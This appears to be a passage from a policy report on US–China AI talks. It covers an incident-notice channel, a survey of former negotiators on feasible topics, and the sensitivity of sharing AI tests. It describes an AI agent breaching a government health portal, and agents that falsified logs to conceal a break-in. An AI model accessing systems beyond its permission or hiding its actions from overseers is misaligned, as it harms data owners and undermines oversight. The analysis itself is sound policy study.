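Choosing that office will be difficult because responsibilities are scattered in both governments, as Asia Society found. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead for the United States, with CAISI providing technical expertise. The department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notices with Moscow. Its Chinese counterpart could be the Foreign Ministry, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Bishop would instead leave Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng in charge, with Kratsios coordinating much of the technical work. Bishop's arrangement fits the present talks better, but the line would still need overnight staff.

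### A worked example: the Australian portal

Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The article does not give dates. If the agent opened non-public files on 18 June 2026, OpenAI learned of this in August, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September, then twelve weeks would have passed between the breach and the notice. The exact days matter less than the order of events and the long gaps.

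If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, none of the proposals could have led the United States to notify China on 18 June, because nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent had done. The earliest possible notice would have been in August, and only if OpenAI had told Washington. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. OpenAI has itself called for governments to set up "secure channels of communication" about threats, as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports, but such channels would not have shortened the delay inside the company.

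If Washington had learned of the breach in August, the next step would have depended on the threshold:

| Source of the threshold | What would call for a notice | Would the portal breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Godek and Elmgren | Whatever the two governments agree | Depends on their definition |
| Elmgren and Koh | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Probably not |
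| Triolo | An autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country | Yes |
| Kyle Chan, Brookings | Serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital | No, unless the access caused such harm |
| US proposal in New York | A national security threat | Unclear |
| Wei and Heim's definition | An event that did or could have caused harm | Yes, if misuse of the files could hurt people |

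Strictly, none of the proposals would have required a notice. Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary channel, and Bessent has not described any obligation. But officials might still have expected one. Under Triolo's proposal, they would have expected it in August. Under Elmgren and Koh's, the breach would probably have waited for a routine exchange. It could also have come up in Godek and Elmgren's dialogue, and they would have the two governments review it together, for example to find out whether the agent had copied the files or entered other systems.

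The American proposal shows how much a threshold depends on which country is the victim. Washington might well see it as a technical fault if an American agent opened a few files in a Chinese health portal, but it would almost certainly treat a Chinese agent in an American government portal as a threat to national security. Negotiators could test a threshold by asking whether they would still accept it if the countries changed places.

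China might also discover the breach first. Asking Washington about it would mean admitting that someone had got in, and Chinese officials might instead conclude that American spies were responsible and say nothing. Elmgren and Koh propose using the channel for accidents and other shared dangers, and handling clearly hostile incidents that someone has attributed to a state through other mechanisms. But in this case the two governments would disagree about whether the breach was an accident. The channel would be most useful when the other side suspects a deliberate act, and that suspicion would also make it hardest to use.

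Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The portal case would not meet that standard on its own, but an agent that moved from a health database into a hospital's control systems might.

### The call that nobody answered

Kimmel warns that a hotline could go unused after a politically sensitive AI incident, as the Defense Telephone Link did in 2023. The US and Chinese militaries had created this line for crises. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on it, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

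Calls had also gone unanswered in crises before the balloon incident. During the 2001 collision crisis, the Chinese side answered no calls for 24 hours, according to Pacific Forum (2022). Elmgren and Koh add that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The two militaries regularly use the defence link for routine contact, but apparently did not use it in 2016, when the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone.

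Better procedures would not have solved this. In 2015 the two militaries agreed on how to use the defence link to notify each other of crises, and added video calls. In 2023, Austin still could not get through. China's defence ministry said that by shooting down the balloon, the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Many analysts think Beijing treats contact partly as something to withhold when it is displeased, whereas Washington sees a hotline as a tool for emergencies. Chinese officers may also be reluctant to speak before their leaders have settled on a position.

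Elmgren and Koh have several answers:

- Civilian agencies would run the channel, because military contacts are especially exposed to political shocks.
- Officials would use it regularly for minor matters, so that it already worked when something serious happened.
- Messages would contain only technical facts, without accusations or intelligence.
- Both governments would recognise it formally and keep investing in it.

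They also think the CAC could pass a notice to technical staff without first sending it to senior political officials. Godek and Elmgren rely more on regular meetings and want the two governments to set up the channel before a crisis.

These measures would help, but none guarantees an answer. The Defense Telephone Link was already in regular use, and the 2022 suspensions included climate talks, so neither regular use nor civilian status fully protects a channel. Elmgren and Koh accept that any US–China channel could be suspended. The best protection is probably a shared fear of AI accidents, because a government that expects to need a warning itself has a reason to keep the channel open. Elmgren and Koh see signs of this fear in China's 2025 emergency response plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

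The form of the message may matter too. Austin needed his counterpart to take his call, which the Chinese side could refuse to do. Calls on the defence link also normally need 48 hours' notice, which is slow for an AI agent that spreads in minutes. A short written notice is easier to receive because nobody has to agree to a conversation or decide how to reply. The nuclear centres work largely this way. After Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023, it said it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under an older agreement. China might likewise find it easier to read a notice than to take a call, even if it never replied.

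The two governments seem to accept that their older channels need improvement. AFP's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump-Xi meet* (2025) reported that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025 he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to re-establish military channels. Ten months later, the two governments were still promising to speed up work on crisis communications.

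### What a notice gives away

If Washington reported to Beijing exactly how an agent had entered the health portal, Chinese technicians could repair the security hole, but they could also look for the same weakness in American portals. The report might also reveal how good the model was at hacking and how the American company had failed to contain it. A vague report would protect these secrets but might look like an attempt to hide something.

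Both governments have reason to be careful about what they put in AI incident reports, because the other side could exploit any flaws the reports reveal. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly discovered software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies use some of them before they are fixed. US agencies also sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use.

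Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to factual, technical information about incidents and exclude intelligence and questions of blame. They also want to make sure neither side gains an unequal advantage. Triolo thinks the channel could still be useful when relations are tense, but that it will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

Their answers also need to separate urgent facts from technical details, which are often the sensitive part. The sender could begin with the time, the affected system, whether the agent was still active and whom to contact. That would be enough for the owner to disconnect the portal and check its records. Details of the method could wait until the owner had repaired the flaw. Security researchers usually disclose software flaws in a similar way, telling the maker first and the public after a fix.

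Even a careful first message could be wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account cited by VOA. A company that trusted falsified logs could unknowingly tell Washington that its agent had read three files when it had read thousands. If the first notice marked each fact as confirmed or provisional, a later correction would be less likely to make that notice look like a lie.

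## Which topics do the reports and former negotiators rate as feasible, and do they agree?

Incident notices are one of many subjects officials could work on. Officials have little time and few experts, so they need some idea of which topics are likely to lead to progress. Most of the groups that wrote agendas relied on their own reasoning to judge this, while Kimmel, the former US diplomat, asked people who had taken part in US–China talks.

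### A survey of negotiators

Kimmel did the research as a fellow at GovAI and published it in ChinaTalk in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. He polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II talks on AI safety. Each person rated twelve possible topics for an official AI dialogue from 1 to 5 for both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress, given the many ways US–China dialogues fail, and value meant how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

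The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these topics would be valuable but disagreed about whether governments could achieve it. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software (code that anyone can read, use and change). The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and also considered them more urgent.

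Kimmel then combined feasibility and value. Four topics led:

- reducing the risk that current or near-future models enable CBRN or explosives threats;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

The former officials gave the first three of these topics no better than an even chance, so the topics must have made the combined list because of either their high value or the Track II group's optimism. Software repair was one of the former officials' two best prospects but is missing from the combined list, presumably because respondents thought it would prevent less harm.

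Kimmel advises the two governments to begin with the most tractable areas. He suggests a working group on CBRN threats because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align. This is a reasonable bet, since a modest chance of preventing a plague may be worth more than a good chance of preventing some computer break-ins. But a diplomat who needed an early success could use the same results to justify starting with software.

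### What thirteen ratings can show

Kimmel interviewed only thirteen people, whom he found through his own professional contacts and, for the Track II group, also through referrals. If one of the seven former officials had changed a score from 2 to 4, the group's average would have risen by about 0.29 points. On a scale from 1 (no chance) to 5 (certainty), that is 7 percentage points, enough to raise a topic from 47 to 54 per cent.

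Whether a topic falls above or below the 50 per cent line also depends on how one converts its score to a percentage. An average of 2.8 is 45 per cent if 1 counts as zero, but 56 per cent if one divides by five. The line is therefore a poor guide to which topics are workable. It is safer to conclude that former officials are pessimistic about most topics than to rely on the exact order in which they ranked them.

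The gap between the two groups is more credible because it appeared on nearly every topic. But the same six Track II participants rated the whole list, so two or three habitual optimists could have produced most of the gap. Each group's experience might also bias its ratings. The former officials remember agreements that collapsed, while the Track II participants meet the Chinese experts most willing to cooperate.

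All seven former officials had worked for the US government, and Kimmel did not poll a comparable group of former Chinese negotiators. Progress depends on both governments, so much of each feasibility score is an American guess about what Chinese officials would accept.

Kimmel took some of the survey's topics from the Oxford study and others from news coverage of the planned dialogue, so the survey can't independently confirm that the Oxford researchers chose well. Three of the four top-rated topics also overlap heavily. Anyone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen would rate CBRN threats, biosecurity controls and non-state actors highly, so the three high ratings are closer to one result than to three.

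### Nuclear risk and software repair

Nuclear risk once looked like an unpromising topic. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, a January 2024 article translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Tsinghua researchers Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng predicted that the two countries would find more common ground outside military affairs. They noted that the United States had removed a passage about human control of nuclear launches from its declaration on military AI, which they attributed to the sensitivity of nuclear forces and the difficulty of inspecting them.

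Ten months later, Biden and Xi affirmed the principle that Washington had removed. This probably explains much of the former officials' confidence, since a topic on which the two governments have already agreed looks feasible. But the 2024 statement involved no inspections and required neither government to give anything up. A next step, such as agreeing on whether AI may filter the warnings that reach a president, would face the obstacles that Wang and Zhu described. A high score for renewing the discussion is therefore weak evidence that the governments could reach that harder agreement.

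Repairing open-source software is appealing because companies in both countries run much of the same code, so one repair protects both, and the repair becomes public anyway. Until a flaw is fixed, though, anyone who knows about it can exploit it, and each government would suspect the other of reporting the minor flaws and keeping the useful ones. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help but the work itself would require close cooperation. Reporting flaws only to the volunteers or companies that maintain the code would avoid most of the danger, but it would leave the two governments little to do together.

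### The reports side by side

None of the other reports is based on a survey, but some grade topics in other ways. The Oxford researchers graded the overlap between documents, and Bucknall and colleagues graded four kinds of risk from joint technical work. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) ranks three broad categories from the International AI Safety Report in words. She calls misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising, followed by malfunctions of advanced systems, where she sees "room for convergence". She thinks systemic risks, such as effects on children, jobs and education, may be the least politically sensitive.

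A topic on Xiao's list can be feasible without being important. Jobs and schools may be where the governments can most easily show goodwill, but neither country needs the other's help to protect its own children, and almost no American agenda includes the subject.

Asia Society compares a few topics with each other. Guest and Williams, like RAND, separate lower-risk topics from the rest without ranking them. Brookings, CNAS (2024) and the Center for American Progress mostly choose topics and argue for them. Sheehan does the same in his Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary, although he comes close to a rating when he calls technical discussions of tests for dangerous capabilities "delicate but doable."

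The first table covers feasibility. It includes the Oxford grades, which measure feasibility only indirectly. "Not rated" means a report left the topic out or did not highlight it among its main results.

| Topic | ChinaTalk survey | Oxford study | Asia Society | Xiao | Chosen without a rating by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Room for convergence on classifying risks | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue; Godek and Elmgren |
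| Testing methods | Not rated | Moderate overlap | Possible between expert bodies, but no agency is in charge | Room for convergence | CNAS; Brookings; Carnegie Endowment |
| Incident sharing | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Room for convergence; start with contact points | CNAS; Center for American Progress; Godek and Elmgren |
| CBRN misuse | Among the four leaders | Moderate overlap | Perhaps the easiest subject for early technical talks | Most promising, starting with biology | Brookings |
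| Cyber misuse | Above 50 per cent with former officials, but only for software repair | Moderate overlap | A likely early subject, but "particularly sensitive" | Most promising | Brookings |
| Loss of control | Not rated | Little in the 2024 documents | Only in the most optimistic case | Not rated | Center for American Progress; National Committee on U.S.-China Relations |
| Red lines | Not rated | Suggested for officials, without a grade | Not rated | Voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities | Center for American Progress; National Committee on U.S.-China Relations |
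| Verification | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Nobody |
| Slowing development | Kimmel expects no early deal | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Center for American Progress |

The second table covers sensitivity, meaning how far talks could reveal secrets or help the other side build more capable or more dangerous systems.

| Topic | Guest and Williams | RAND | Bucknall and colleagues |
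|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Not rated | Not rated | Minimal risk, as part of protocols |
| Testing methods | Low risk for rules on testing | Technical work is safer to avoid | Minimal to moderate risk |
| Incident sharing | Not rated | Lower risk for lessons about reporting | Minimal risk for defining incidents |
| CBRN misuse | Low risk in general terms; withhold the tests | Not rated | Tests involve sensitive security information |
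| Cyber misuse | Low risk in general terms; withhold the tests | Tests could help train the skill | Tests can involve sensitive knowledge of hacking |
| Loss of control | Low risk, including technical detail of some tests | Not rated | Not rated |
| Red lines | Low risk | Lower risk | Minimal risk, as part of protocols |
| Verification | Not rated | Not rated | Minimal to moderate risk |
| Slowing development | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

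CBRN misuse, especially with biological weapons, has the highest ratings in the first table and some of the lowest in the second. Both governments want to keep instructions for making a pathogen from terrorists because they are dangerous in anyone's hands. For the same reason, neither wants to tell the other's experts exactly which steps a model must not teach. Bucknall and colleagues use CBRN tests as their example of safety work that could leak national-security information.

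Experts can discuss loss of control quite safely, but that is little use if diplomats don't want to raise it. Guest and Williams were willing to let experts share technical details of tests for it, but Asia Society expects the subject to reach the official agenda only if things go very well. In 2024, Wang and Zhu wrote that talk of a superintelligence wiping out humanity had a touch of science fiction and romanticism. Chinese officials take the danger much more seriously now, so Asia Society's forecast may prove too cautious.

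Cyber misuse divides the reports most. Xiao calls it a logical starting point, and the American side has a strong interest too, since Bessent has warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, according to Singer's Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary. Asia Society expects cybersecurity to be among the first subjects, but warns that recent Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure make it especially hard to discuss. The analysts contrast cybersecurity with CBRN risks, but they spell out the C in CBRN as chemical and then seem to use it for cyber, so it is unclear whether they think talks about chemical weapons would be easy or hard.

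The three reports in the second table all put red lines among the safer topics, but the US government has since become more secretive about thresholds. The cyber tests under Trump's June 2026 executive order use a classified benchmark. Asia Society says that publishing the level at which a model causes concern could reveal something about American cyber operations. Officials could still share a red line in words, such as a rule that no model may copy itself without permission, but they would find it much harder to share the score at which a model's hacking ability counts as dangerous.

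None of the agendas in the first table includes verification, although Bucknall and colleagues think it especially suitable for cooperation. One reason is that most of the agendas avoid binding promises, which leaves little to verify. Kimmel adds that China is reluctant to offer the openness that arms control depends on. Beijing is building up its nuclear forces instead of negotiating from a weaker position, and he expects it to take the same approach to AI.

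Kimmel criticizes "Plan A", a scenario in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks Beijing might see such a deal as a covert way to contain China.

Scientists can still prepare methods before politicians want them. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check nuclear tests. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. A treaty limiting the size of underground tests had been unratified since 1974, and it came into force in 1990. AI has no similar treaty that could be ratified once verification methods improved, so similar research would take longer to be useful.

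### Getting round the sensitive parts

The reports deal with the biological problem mainly by separating the shared aim from the technical detail. In the best-known version, Knight and Singer propose that the two countries discuss how to look for dangers without revealing what their testers find. Other proposals separate the aim from the detail by time, place or type of promise.

Kimmel would start with easy exchanges of information and move up to "genuine technical and political cooperation". This gives people time to build trust, but the US government would eventually have to decide whether to let an American virologist share something it would rather keep secret, and a year of pleasant meetings might not persuade it to.

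Sheehan would leave sensitive tests to the official dialogue and less sensitive subjects to Track II. Officials can at least decide what to disclose and take responsibility for it. However, he accepts that in some areas, working out how to test for an ability is close to working out how to build it, and that remains true in official talks.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries acknowledge shared views or pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Coordination on biological weapons might mean that both governments announce that developers must check whether a new model helps beginners make a pathogen. Each government would use its own secret test, so they would share no technical information, but neither would learn whether the other's test worked.

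Another approach is to share safeguards without sharing the tests, and Asia Society describes an American precedent for this. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting. The agency and the company also built classifiers, programs that flag conversations that appear to be about making a nuclear weapon. Developers have begun to share the method behind these classifiers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

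This shows that a government can keep its tests classified while other developers benefit from part of the work. Sharing that work with China would be harder, because someone with a copy of a filter can try thousands of questions and learn roughly which information is considered dangerous. China could also use a good filtering method to censor political speech. Sharing a description of the general method would carry less risk than sharing the finished program.

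For cyberattacks, Xiao suggests that the two governments identify categories of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled activities. They could promise not to attack hospitals, for example, without discussing how to hack one. But criminals wouldn't sign such an agreement, so it would mostly restrain the two states, even though Xiao includes it under misuse by non-state actors.

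Each of these methods makes the talks safer by leaving out something useful. This makes Kimmel's combined score harder to interpret, because a rating for "CBRN threats" doesn't show which version of the topic respondents had in mind. They may have given a high value to serious technical cooperation and a fair chance of success to a general exchange of views. If so, the combined score overstates the topic's prospects, because neither version is both as valuable and as feasible as the ratings suggest.

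### Which offices would do the work?

Even a topic that both governments like will stall if nobody is responsible for pursuing it. Asia Society calls the split between the people who can test models and the people with authority the "expertise-authority gap". The gap affects some topics more than others.

For nuclear and radiological risks, the United States has a capable office in the NNSA, and Asia Society says the agency's experts would be hard to leave out of talks on CBRN threats. China has no equally clear equivalent. Its technical institutes don't appear to have tested models with security agencies under classified conditions, as their American counterparts have. American experts might therefore find nobody on the Chinese side who could both follow the discussion and act on it.

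The National Security Agency has the expertise on cyber risks, but it spies on China and conducts its own cyber operations. Asia Society doubts that it belongs in the first meetings. If the agency were left out, the American side would discuss hacking without its best-informed experts. Bessent's staff at the Treasury is small, and the department has not traditionally had a large role in AI.

The Chinese negotiators have a similar weakness. According to Asia Society, the commerce and foreign ministries can attend talks but can't direct the agencies that deal with security, the military and industry. He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart, oversees finance and trade. The internet regulator answers to a Party commission on which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a senior position. He Lifeng may therefore agree to exchange safety tests and still have to persuade a different part of the leadership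 to produce them.

Testing is also difficult because Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a system's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington can easily interpret this as a request for American technology. Asia Society adds that US officials, including those from CAISI, have had little serious contact with China's AI safety researchers, even at international summits that both attended.

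Asia Society's analysts expect a process of at least a year or two, with expert exchanges, political supervision and a few narrow confidence-building measures, but no single treaty. They accept that distrust and competition remain the basic problem. They blame the collapse of the Geneva channel in 2024 mainly on its reliance on generalist diplomats and White House staff, which seems too simple. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* lists the US Commerce Department among the participants in Geneva, along with China's internet regulator and its industry and science ministries. The two sides still exchanged complaints, even though several of the right agencies attended.

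Kimmel's examples also suggest limits to what better institutions can do. The Defense Telephone Link had a clear owner on each side in 2023, and the Chinese military still didn't connect the call. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed on a statement about nuclear weapons that didn't require anyone to be able to evaluate a frontier model. Institutions probably matter least for a declaration, more for an incident channel, and most for regular exchanges of tests, where somebody has to prepare new material for every meeting.

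Xiao borrows the phrase "expertise-authority gap" and uses it mainly for the distance between governments and experts in companies and universities. She proposes that each country begin by naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, and these could later develop into a proper crisis mechanism. This is one of the more feasible ideas on any of the lists because neither government would first have to settle who is in charge of AI.

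The sources disagree about whether the talks should concentrate on civilian or military AI. In their April 2025 Sandia paper, Noelle Camp and Michael Bachman suggest that official talks focus on military uses, because the Trump administration doesn't want to burden American companies. They also fear that competition will make both sides reluctant to accept limits on industry, particularly after the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Depp, writing for CNAS a year earlier, expected civilian testing to be the easier subject, and Wang and Zhu also considered nonmilitary topics more promising.

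Events have partly supported each view. The only firm understanding, reached in 2024, concerned nuclear weapons. But Bessent expects the new dialogue to include an exchange on testing advanced models before release, and American companies make many of those models. Washington now seems willing to discuss commercial AI as long as the talks focus on security and lead to no binding limits on companies.

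Camp and Bachman also considered differences in values an obstacle, because Biden's policy referred to democracy and human rights while China stressed each country's right to govern AI in its own way. They thought this might matter less under Trump, whose first AI order of 2025 mentions neither democracy nor human rights. The disagreement over the United Nations would remain, since they expected the administration to resist giving an international body power over American companies.

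Camp and Bachman's advice on participants bears most directly on biological misuse. They found that people with foreign-policy or military backgrounds dominated the existing unofficial dialogues, which had too few technical experts and people from industry. Of the eight Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues on AI between the two countries from 2022 to the spring of 2024, only two focused on the safety and governance of the most advanced models. Camp and Bachman work for a laboratory that serves the NNSA, so they have an interest in recommending national laboratories for this work. But they are probably right, because it takes a biologist to know which details of a test are harmless enough to share.
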